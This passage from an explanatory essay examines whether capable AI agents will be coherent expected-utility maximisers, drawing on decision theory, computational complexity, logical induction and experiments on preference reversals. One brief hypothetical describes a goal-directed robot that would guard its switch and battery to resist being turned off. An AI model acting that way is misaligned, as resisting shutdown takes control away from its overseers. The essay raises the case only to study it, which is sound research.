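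Baccelli also describes a version with two currencies. Suppose Ben is indifferent between winning $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry, and that a dollar will buy one pound if it rains but only half a pound if it stays dry. If we assume that dollars have a constant value to him, his credence in rain is 1/2. If we assume that pounds do, he must think dry weather is twice as likely as rain, because he values half a pound if it stays dry as much as one pound if it rains, and his credence in rain is 1/3.

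Some theorists respond by asking people for their credences instead of inferring them from choices. Others hold that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent can influence the event, as when a shopkeeper can reduce the risk of fire. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't necessary, and that under certain assumptions the problem affects expected utility theory more than its rivals. If so, the beliefs of a fully coherent agent may be harder to infer from its choices than those of an agent that breaks some of the axioms.

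An observer can infer an agent's beliefs much more easily if they already know what the agent wants. Levine imagines an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. A hidden factor determines which treatment works. An experimenter controls the chance that the factor is present, tells the agent what it is, and notes when the agent changes its choice. Suppose treatment A can work only when the factor is present, B can work only when it is absent, and the agent switches to A when the chance reaches 40%. Then 0.4 times A's success rate must equal 0.6 times B's, so the agent acts as if A is one and a half times as effective as B.

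Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt extended this method into a theorem about a broad class of one-off decisions. If an agent chooses almost optimally however the experimenter alters its environment, the experimenter can infer from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The theorem assumes that the utility is known, and it doesn't show that the agent stores such a model internally. Researchers who infer a language model's hidden beliefs from its answers must also limit how freely they can adjust their interpretation to fit the data.

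### What a restriction on outcomes achieves

Wentworth and Lorell reply in *A simple toy coherence theorem* that the triviality objection usually misunderstands the claim. In their view, a coherent agent maximises utility over some specific kind of thing, such as the state of the world at a chosen time. In their theorem, described earlier, only the final state has value.

The theorem rules out the taxi passenger's habit, for example. Suppose rides are free and, at each of two steps, she can stay where she is or go to either of the other two cities. She always moves to the next city in her circle.

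| Start | After one ride | Final city |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | San Francisco | San Jose |
| San Francisco | San Jose | Berkeley |
| San Jose | Berkeley | San Francisco |

She could finish in any city from any start, so her habit is optimal only if she always finishes in a city with the highest value. She finishes in San Jose, Berkeley or San Francisco depending on where she began, so the habit is optimal only if all three have the highest value and she doesn't care which one she ends up in.

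The general proof works backwards from the end. If V(S, t) is the value of being in state S at time t, then

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach in one move. An optimal agent always moves to a state with the highest value. If it sometimes picks A when it could have had B, and at the same time step sometimes picks B when it could have had A, then A and B must have equal values. The final states it reaches from A and from B must then be equally valuable too. These ties form chains, so if X ties with Y and Y with Z, X ties with Z. The theorem excludes exactly those policies whose ties link all the final states.

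This is a weak restriction. Suppose the passenger finishes in San Francisco when she starts there or in Berkeley, but finishes in Berkeley when she starts in San Jose. Her choices between San Francisco and Berkeley are inconsistent, but they are optimal if those two cities are worth 1 and San Jose is worth 0. In a world with a million final states, all within reach, an agent could avoid just one, choose erratically among the rest, and still satisfy the restriction. We can rule out more behaviour by also specifying which outcomes are better. If the outcome is the passenger's bank balance and more is better, paying $150 for a trip that earns nothing is a mistake.

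The theorem also covers nearly optimal agents. If the passenger's circular habit always brings her within $5 of the best available result, the three cities can differ in value by at most $5. But the theorem no longer holds if the agent also receives rewards along the way. If each ride in the circle earns her a point, her habit is optimal again, and Wentworth and Lorell show that suitable rewards at earlier steps can make any policy optimal. They conclude that coherence is informative mainly about agents that act now to achieve something much later. Wentworth's *Coherence of caches and agents* relies on the same restriction to long-term utility.

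The proof also fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. Someone might go to San Francisco to find out whether a museum is open, then have good reason to return to Berkeley. Wentworth and Lorell call this limit the most important sense in which their theorem is a toy.

A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why we should expect a superintelligent system to have utilities of the restricted kind. One reason is that developers often score AI systems on results, such as whether a program passes its tests. If rides cost money and the score depends only on the final balance, training will discourage circular trips. But developers also reward conduct along the way, such as asking permission before deleting files, and a system that cares about this has preferences about histories, not just final outcomes. Whether the restriction holds therefore depends on how the system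 was trained rather than on the axioms.

### What a test must fix in advance

A researcher testing an AI system for coherence must decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the system's behaviour. For a purchasing agent, the outcome might be the money and stock left at the end of the month. The researcher must also rule out widespread indifference, for example by assuming that the agent prefers more money to less, because any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent between all outcomes. Finally, the researcher must limit the beliefs that could explain a strange purchase, perhaps by telling the agent the relevant odds. If the agent then buys and resells the same chairs at a loss, it has failed the test, and the researcher can't explain the loss afterwards by supposing that the agent enjoys trading chairs.

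Software is easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can restore a program to an earlier state, including its memory, and offer it a different choice. This mostly answers the objection that no situation ever repeats, but not Shah's objection, because his method already assumes a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation.

Researchers who don't know a system's goals can limit the goals they consider to simple ones. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* suggests counting a policy as coherent if it is optimal for a simple reward function. A robot that makes a thousand twitches, each left or right at random, would usually fail this test because its reward function would have to be about as long as the list of twitches. A robot that always twitches left would pass because its reward function only has to reward twitching left.

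Bales suggests assuming that an AI system's credences roughly match the evidence, and that its utility function is simple or resembles those that current training methods produce. He considers the need for such assumptions a serious drawback, because the original argument was meant to support predictions about advanced AI from very little knowledge of how it works.

### Coherent agents without goals

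*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's argument in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. The comment accepts this reasoning but argues that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. The pressure that Grace describes is one possible connection, though she agrees in her AI Impacts article that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

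A robot that only ever twitches and a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible both maximise a utility function, and they might look identical on an ordinary day. The difference between them matters most when someone tries to switch them off. The first would do nothing to resist, but the second would have a reason to protect its battery and guard the switch. An agent can also have goals without being fully coherent. For example, Thornley's proposed agents would work to earn money before a shutdown while having no preference about when the shutdown comes.

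Among agents that do have goals, how much use they have for more resources depends on how far those goals extend. Bales's example is a utility function that gives one point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with that function could always use more computers and more time. An agent that cared only about winning its current game would have far less use for them, and it could be just as coherent. Bales therefore suggests that learning what goals AI systems are likely to have may tell us more than learning that they maximise expected utility. He would still keep expected utility theory as one model alongside game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

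## Coherence under limited computing power

Most of the examples so far involve a few options and one or two uncertain facts, but a real-world agent faces far more of both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that AI alignment researchers have traditionally accepted that humans often violate expected utility theory, but assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will comply with it. Complying exactly in every situation would take more computing power than any machine could have.

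### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose an agent runs a factory and is unsure which of its machines are working. A complete set of credences assigns a probability to every combination of working and broken machines. With n machines, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

| Yes-or-no facts | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 | about 1 billion |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The last number is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10⁸⁰. Ordinary problems can reach it. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) describes an investor who watches ten securities over thirty periods. Each security gives a good or bad signal in each period, which makes 300 yes-or-no facts.

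An agent can avoid storing such a table by using a Bayesian network, which records only the direct effects of facts on one another. If each of 300 machines depends directly on at most three others, the agent needs at most 300 × 2³ = 2,400 numbers, and these determine a coherent probability for every combination. The agent still has to use the numbers to answer particular questions, such as how likely machine 12 is to be working now that machine 200 has stopped.

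### Calculations that take too long

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size n, such as n². A problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution this quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

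In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. Some variables represent the puzzle's unknowns, each true with probability 0.5, and a final variable is true if all the puzzle's conditions hold and false otherwise. The final variable has a probability above 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an agent that could calculate this probability quickly could also quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

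Approximate probabilities are no easier to guarantee than exact ones. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any error bound below 0.5 is NP-hard when estimating the probability of something given an observation. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5.

An agent may also be unable to tell whether its credences are coherent. Suppose it has a credence in each of several hundred statements such as "the pump or the fan is broken". These credences are coherent if some assignment of probabilities to all the possible combinations of facts would produce them. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is called probabilistic satisfiability, and computer scientists proved in the 1980s that it is NP-hard. If the agent is certain of every statement, the problem reduces to deciding whether all the statements can be true together, which is also NP-hard.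 Omohundro expected agents to want to repair their own incoherence, but they may fail to find it.

Choosing well can be as hard as forming beliefs. In an example from Bossaerts and colleagues, someone packs a bag from ten items with different values and weights, up to a total weight of 265. One obvious method starts with the items that have the most value per unit of weight and stops when nothing else fits. This gives a bag worth 322, but the best selection is worth 375. A computer can easily check all 1,024 selections from ten items, but every extra item doubles the number, and the general problem is NP-hard. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that many economic decisions contain this problem or one like it, so nobody could always find the option with the highest expected utility.

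An agent whose choices match an expected-utility maximiser's in every case has solved the same hard problems, even if it used another method. This difficulty therefore remains if, as economists often reply, people only behave as if they maximised expected utility. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and two colleagues examined five readings of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the difficulty. The same difficulty applies to the forecast that AI agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

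The difficulty can arise even with two options and two possible states of the world. Suppose a doctor must choose one of two treatments for a patient who has one of two diseases.

| | Value if disease 1 | Value if disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 10 | 4 |
| Treatment B | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a doctor must use a test result to choose between two treatments when the patient could have either of two diseases. The doctor knows exactly how the test works but hasn't been told how likely each result is under each disease. Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that, under standard assumptions, no fast method picks the better treatment for every possible test. The proof constructs tests for which the right treatment depends on whether more than half of a vast number of cases meet some condition, which is a hard counting problem. The result holds unless one treatment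 is best for both diseases, in which case the doctor can ignore the test.

Accepting a slightly worse treatment doesn't make the problem much easier. A doctor who always gives treatment A gets at least half the best available value, since 4 is half of 8. Liu shows that no fast deterministic method can guarantee even 51% after every result of every possible test. The problem becomes manageable if the doctor cares only about the average over many patients and the test has a limited number of possible results. The doctor can then simulate the test many times for each disease, count how often each result occurs, and use the counts to approximate the probabilities.

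### What worst cases leave open

These results all concern guarantees, so they depend on the hardest cases, which an agent may seldom meet. Exact inference is fast in a Bayesian network shaped like a tree. Dagum and Luby later found a fast way to approximate answers in networks that contain no probabilities close to 0, at least when there are few observations. Known algorithms can also pack a bag to within 1% of the best possible value in reasonable time. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that many other problems are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly, but an agent's work might not involve them.

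Difficulty also varies between cases of the same size. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, people chose which of ten to twelve items to pack in a bag. About 77% found the best selection in the easiest cases, but only about 7% did in the hardest. For several well-known problems, the hardest cases cluster in a narrow range. Researchers know little about how often everyday decisions fall in that range, although many of the real cases they have examined were hard.

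The same limits protect an incoherent agent from exploitation, because a bookmaker may not be able to find the right bets either. However, a bookmaker who starts from the answer doesn't have to search for them. Suppose a bookmaker multiplies two secret primes, each three hundred digits long, and shows an agent the product. The agent must set prices for bets on the last digit of the smaller prime. Every prime that long ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so for each of these digits the agent charges 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is correct. The bookmaker buys the winning ticket and makes 75 cents.

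### Learning by thinking

The agent's four prices add up to $1, and it is hard to see how it could have set better ones. But exact coherence would have required a price of $1 for the correct digit and $0 for the others, because the smaller prime follows logically from the product. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

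More computing power would not fully solve the problem. Barkley Rosser's strengthened version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computer program can produce exactly coherent credences for all statements of arithmetic, however long it runs.

In Yudkowsky's lemma example, an agent that isn't logically omniscient has a credence of 0.3 in a theorem until someone mentions a lemma that would help to prove it. Suppose the agent now gives the lemma a credence of 0.8, and the theorem a credence of 0.5 if the lemma is true and 0.05 if it is false. Its credence in the theorem has then risen to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. The agent has made no new observation of the world, so conditionalization gives it no reason to change its credence, but staying at 0.3 would mean ignoring something it has just worked out.

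Scientists also learn this way. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity. When physicists found that the theory explained the oddity, they became more confident in the theory, even though the observations were old. An ideal Bayesian would have considered every possible theory from the start and already taken Mercury's orbit into account.

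### Doing well on a limited machine

On Arbital, Yudkowsky finds it plausible that advanced agents will appear to humans to strictly obey some bounded version of Bayesian rationality. He admits that the idea has a large gap, because nobody knows what the bounded version would be. Researchers have proposed several standards that could fill it.

The economist Herbert Simon suggested in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone looking for a flat will accept any that she rates at least 7 out of 10. If she sees a flat rated 8 before one rated 9, she takes the 8, but if she sees the 9 first, she takes that. An observer who ignored the order, and the time and effort of searching, would find her choices inconsistent.

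Simon also described the problem as finding the best decision when the computation needed to reach it counts against it. But working out how much computation to use also takes computation, which creates a regress. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment.

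For example, suppose a post office gives its sorting program one point for each letter sorted correctly and subtracts one for each mistake. On the current computer, one program sorts 1,000 letters an hour with 90% accuracy, for a score of 900 − 100 = 800. Another is 99% accurate but sorts only 500 letters an hour, for a score of 495 − 5 = 490. The faster program is better on this computer. If the post office buys a computer twice as fast but still has only 1,000 letters an hour to sort, the more accurate program is better because it scores 990 − 10 = 980, while the other still scores 800.

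Russell and Subramanian suspected, but had not proved, that simple designs which would reach the right answer given enough time are poor starting points for bounded optimality. If so, building a coherent reasoner first and speeding it up later may be a poor approach.

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply similar ideas to human psychology, in what they call resource-rational analysis. They specify a problem, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes, then calculate which strategy does best when that time and effort are taken into account. They and their colleagues have used it to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard.

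Suppose an agent estimates a delivery time by starting from a number in the question and moving halfway towards its best estimate with each step of thought. If its best estimate is 50 minutes, three steps take it from 10 to 45, or from 90 to 55. A fourth step would improve either answer by 2.5 minutes, and the agent stops if that isn't worth the effort. It will then give different estimates of the same delivery time, depending on the number in the question.

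Humans can easily predict this incoherence, and it does some harm, but removing it would use more resources than it would save. Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to find any large, predictable flaw worth removing. That becomes more likely as computation gets cheaper, but resource-rational analysis gives no reason to expect it in every case. Bales's argument about the drawbacks and benefits of avoiding exploitation supports the same conclusion.

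Some researchers doubt that any general principle is adequate. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) contrasts these proposals with the approach of Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, who would replace general standards of optimality with a collection of simple rules of thumb.

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel keep coherence as the ideal and ask whether a limited agent gains by getting closer to it. Ana, who had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, would lose 20 cents on two tickets and get an inaccuracy score of 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she moves halfway to the nearest coherent credences, to 0.55 and 0.55, her loss falls to 10 cents and her score improves to 0.505 in either case. If she instead lowers only her credence in no rain, to 0.5, her loss also falls to 10 cents, but her score in dry weather worsens to 0.61. So becoming less incoherent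 is sure to improve accuracy only if the agent moves in the right direction, and finding that direction may take a lot of computation.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is the most developed theory of how an agent without logical omniscience should form credences. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent as a market for shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the agent's credence in that statement. The agent posts new prices every day, while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems.

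The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Each program's computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

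For instance, suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risking only the money it spent before the statement was proved, and its profits would then grow by 50 cents a day without limit. The bookmaker with the secret primes doesn't count as exploiting the market, because he makes only a limited profit from one hard fact. The criterion is therefore weaker than de Finetti's ban on Dutch books, which an agent could satisfy only by knowing every logical truth.

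Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program lists all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one fund, in which traders further down the list have less weight. On day n, it searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the fund can never gain more than $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, so no trader can.

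Suitable prices exist only if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents today." A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always profit. If its orders must change smoothly from buying to selling, then at some price it does neither.

A logical inductor can recognise a pattern long before anyone proves each instance of it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes vastly longer to run on each successive input. For large enough n, the inductor is confident by day n that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take centuries. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. Its credences also come to approximately satisfy the martingale property,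 so it doesn't expect further thought to move them in a particular direction.

The price of each statement in a logical inductor's market converges over time, and only the limiting prices are guaranteed to obey the probability axioms. On any day, the market may price both a statement and its negation at 60 cents. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers and the market would still meet the logical induction criterion, because traders can't make unlimited profits in a finite number of days. No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long the inductor will take to become and remain 99% confident of it.

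Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. The same researchers describe logical induction as a partial solution in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Even so, Levine suggests a use for the idea in AI safety. An AI agent that can read another program's code could use logical induction to estimate the chance that the program will cooperate, before the agent has a proof either way.

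### Changing credences without observations

In *Radical Probabilism*, the AI researcher Abram Demski follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who kept the probability axioms but dropped the further assumptions that strict Bayesians make about learning. Strict Bayesians assume that credences change only in response to observations, that an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, and that observing something doesn't change any credence that was already conditional on it. Together, these assumptions make conditionalization the only permissible way to learn.

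Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth glimpsed by candlelight. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks the cloth is equally likely to be green or blue, and gives green cloth a 0.4 chance of selling and blue cloth a 0.8 chance, so his credence that it will sell is 0.6. The glimpse raises his credence in green to 0.8, though he isn't certain of anything he saw. His credence in a sale becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. Radical probabilism allows this change, and it also allows an agent to become more confident in a theorem just by thinking about it.

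Lewis's Dutch book doesn't threaten a radical probabilist, because the bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will respond to evidence. But if the agent's credence in some claim swung between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, a trader could still exploit it by repeatedly buying tickets at 20 cents and selling them at 80 cents. A radical probabilist's credences must therefore settle down eventually.

A strict Bayesian could answer that any change of this kind is conditionalization on some unnamed piece of evidence, provided no credence rises from 0. For example, moving from 0.3 to 0.41 in the lemma case is correct if the evidence is about 1.6 times as likely when the theorem is true as when it is false. But if thinking of a lemma counts as evidence of whatever strength the change requires, conditionalization allows almost any change of mind, just as Shah's utility functions fit any behaviour.

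### When coherence gets in the way

Logical induction comes closest to supporting the prediction that capable agents will be coherent, since it describes agents whose beliefs approach coherence as they think for longer. But it covers only beliefs, and it allows any amount of incoherence over a finite period. Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis instead predict that capable agents will use their available computing power well. The two predictions would largely agree if coherence always helped an agent use its computing power well.

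The economist Modibo Camara has shown that coherence can instead hinder an agent with limited computing power. In an example from his *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (2020), an insurance company decides which of its clients' contracts to accept, and it values each extra dollar less the more money it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has $9 million and its utility is the natural logarithm of its final wealth in millions. Two clients offer contracts that each earn the company $8 million in a dry year and lose it $4 million in a wet one, and dry and wet years are equally likely.

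| Decision | Wealth if dry | Wealth if wet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept neither | 9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Accept one | 17 | 5 | 2.22 |
| Accept both | 25 | 1 | 1.61 |

The company should accept exactly one of these two contracts. With hundreds of different contracts, however, finding the best combination is NP-hard. The company could save time by judging each contract separately, but it would then accept both contracts in this pair. Its choices would be coherent, because they would maximise the sum of the utilities of the separate contracts, but the company doesn't want to maximise that sum.

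Alternatively, the company could use a "greedy" rule of thumb, which is fast and, in Camara's example, guarantees at least half of the best possible expected utility. But its choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. Camara proves that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no rule that is both fast and coherent can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, not even 1%. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) extends the result to many other goals. For these goals, an agent's choices can be any two of quick to compute, close to optimal, and consistent with the expected utility axioms, but not all three.

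If developers trained an agent on such problems with a fixed computing budget and scored it on total results, training could therefore favour the incoherent rule. This could happen even if competent exploiters were present, because the coherent rule does worse by the company's own standards. But Camara's results, like the earlier ones, concern guarantees over every possible set of options, and a fast coherent rule might do well on the sets an agent actually faces.

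Yudkowsky's forecast that capable agents will appear coherent to humans could hold in these cases too. Humans might know that a greedy rule will sometimes choose badly among hundreds of contracts, but they would struggle to predict a specific mistake because they would have to find a better combination themselves. With only two or three contracts, they could predict a mistake much more easily, but the agent could also check every combination.

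Coherence and speed don't conflict when decisions affect each other in only limited ways. Camara's example is a consumer who chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. For each location, she can decide on the sunscreen and the coat separately, then compare the locations. An AI agent whose decisions can be separated like this could be coherent with little computation. One that manages hundreds of interacting risks might have to give up some coherence or accept worse results.

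## Evidence from people, animals, firms and markets

People, animals and companies have long faced the kinds of pressure that, according to the forecast, will make AI agents coherent. When they choose badly, they lose things, and they may then learn or be replaced by rivals that choose better. If these pressures are strong, they should have visibly affected how people, animals and companies behave.

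### Whether losses teach consistency

Psychologists have studied an inconsistency called preference reversal since the 1960s. In a classic experiment, people considered two bets. One gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The other gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people preferred to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

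Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, explain how a trader could profit from someone who prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3. She has lost $2 and holds no bet.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put people through losing trades of this kind. Reversals fell from 39 to 5 among participants who faced at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit. The participants also avoided the trap with new pairs of bets. In a later experiment by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% over nine rounds, and the improvement carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences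 such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants mostly repaired the inconsistency by lowering their price for the riskier bet, the kind of small adjustment Grace expects when an agent resolves a conflict between its preferences.

Ordinary markets seldom punish inconsistency in an obvious way. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that most people meet an obvious money pump only in a confidence trick. They may protect themselves by ignoring unsolicited offers, without making their preferences any more consistent. To test whether trading alone makes people more consistent, the researchers had 175 students price two bets in repeated auctions, where nobody exploited inconsistent prices. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. At the end, each student chose between the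 bets. Selling prices contradicted this choice for 59 students in the first round and 61 in the sixth.

People also often demand more money to sell something than they would pay to buy it, but this inconsistency did shrink. By the sixth round, the gap was no longer statistically clear in the market prices, although it persisted in individual students' valuations.

Loomes and colleagues also explain why an auction might correct some errors but not others. Someone who values a bet at £3 but bids £5 will overpay if the market price is £4, and she can learn from the loss. If the price is £6, she buys nothing, so she has no loss to learn from.

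Experience in real markets may also make people's choices more consistent. List found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders at a sportscard market. These traders might have been more consistent before they began trading, so List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to give people trading experience. They asked children and teenagers at a shopping mall to choose snacks from 11 menus, then checked whether a single ranking could explain each person's choices. It could for 66% of those who already took part in the sportscard market and 34% of those who didn't. They then gave some of the nonparticipants about $25 worth of cards to trade.

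Seven months later, newcomers who had traded their cards made about two fewer inconsistent choices than before, while newcomers who had received no cards and stayed out of the market barely changed. The test used different snacks, so anything the traders had learned from trading cards carried over to another kind of choice. But only 104 of the original 277 participants returned. An analysis that compared participants by whether they had received cards, to avoid comparing keen traders with everyone else, gave estimates too imprecise to rule out no effect.

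### Whether consistent people do better

The strongest evidence that consistency is associated with success comes from an experiment with Dutch households that Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published in 2014. Participants divided money between two risky accounts at varying rates of return, and the researchers scored how closely each person's choices fitted some utility function. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for many other differences between households. The result doesn't establish that consistency made people richer, because careful people may both choose consistently in experiments and manage their money well.

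Another experiment, in which Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems, points the other way. According to Arkes and colleagues, participants who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after adjusting for income, attitudes to risk and success at school. An observer who counted only money would therefore have favoured the inconsistent participants. But expected utility theory doesn't require people to maximise cash, so the consistent participants need not have failed by their own standards.

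For beliefs, the natural measure of success is accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed 133 people at a conference, nearly all of them economists, about screening for prostate cancer. The interviewer told them that 5% of men in a certain group test positive and 2.5% have the disease. He then asked how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive. Since both answers depend on the same overlap between having cancer and testing positive,

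P(cancer given positive) × 5% = P(positive given cancer) × 2.5%.

The first answer must therefore be half the second. Answers of 30% and 60% are consistent, and so are 5% and 10%. Only 24 respondents gave answers in exactly that ratio, and 36 gave a first answer above 50%, which is impossible given the figures they had just heard.

The researchers measured accuracy with two other questions, about a man's lifetime chances of getting prostate cancer and of dying from it. Inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), and the 24 consistent respondents were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. This is weak evidence about beliefs in general, because it compares a short test of probabilistic reasoning with knowledge of two medical facts. It also doesn't contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which compares an incoherent forecast with a better version of the same forecast,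 not one person with another.

Coherence may be a better guide to accuracy when both are measured on the same questions. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and three colleagues asked forecasters for extra probabilities that were logically related to the ones of interest. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. The resulting group forecasts were more accurate than a simple average. Forecasters who understand a question may find it easier to give coherent answers, in which case coherence would be a sign of knowledge without being its cause.

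### What inconsistency costs in practice

Arkes and colleagues, who reject coherence as a universal standard of rationality, searched for evidence that violating it is costly. In 107 articles on money pumps and cyclic preferences, they found no case of anyone repeatedly losing money through such preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four measured a cost, and all four found that exploitation reduced either the number of reversals or the losses from them. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of costly incoherence and received ten suggestions, only one of which they thought worth examining further. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Few researchers had looked, perhaps because most thought the costs were obvious.

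In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index, which uses shopping records to estimate how much money an exploiter could take from a household whose choices are inconsistent. The following example uses an invented household.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
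| Week 1 | $4 | $2 | 2 coffee, 1 tea | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $4 | 1 coffee, 2 tea | $10 | $8 |

The household paid $2 extra in week 1 to get the first basket instead of the second, and $2 extra in week 2 to get the second instead of the first. If its tastes were the same in both weeks, a trader could charge it $2 for each swap, or $4 in all. The index is the trader's profit divided by what the household spent on the purchases in the cycle, here $4 / $20, or 20%.

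Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, reanalysed the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks, the same data that Echenique, Lee and Shum had used. Inconsistent purchases appeared in 396 households, whose index averaged about 6% and reached 28% at most. Averaging over every cycle is NP-hard, and 25 observations alone allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so Kader estimates the average from random samples. An exploiter's task would be easier, because all but one of the inconsistent households had at least one cycle of just two purchases, as in the table, and a known algorithm finds the most profitable cycle without listing them all.

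The 6% is a share of the spending within cycles, not of the whole grocery bill, and nobody actually took it. To do so, a trader would have had to know each household's past purchases, stock the right groceries and persuade the household to swap. Some of the apparent inconsistency may also reflect changes that the records don't show, such as house guests. Inconsistency was common in these households, but it could have cost them only a modest amount and probably cost them much less.

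Inconsistent people may also lose out in bargaining, though less visibly. List and Millimet found that markets in which every buyer was an inexperienced, inconsistent child still became efficient after a few rounds, with nearly all the worthwhile trades taking place. But the sellers took more of the gains than when the buyers were experienced and consistent. The children's inexperience may explain this more than their inconsistency does, since the two groups of buyers differed in both.

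### Animals that choose in circles

Natural selection may favour choices that look cyclic, even though it has had far longer to work than any market. Arkes and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer consider an animal trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one unit in each period, and dies if it runs out. It can feed in three places, where a successful search yields two units.

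| Place | Chance of finding food | Chance of death from a predator | Average change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

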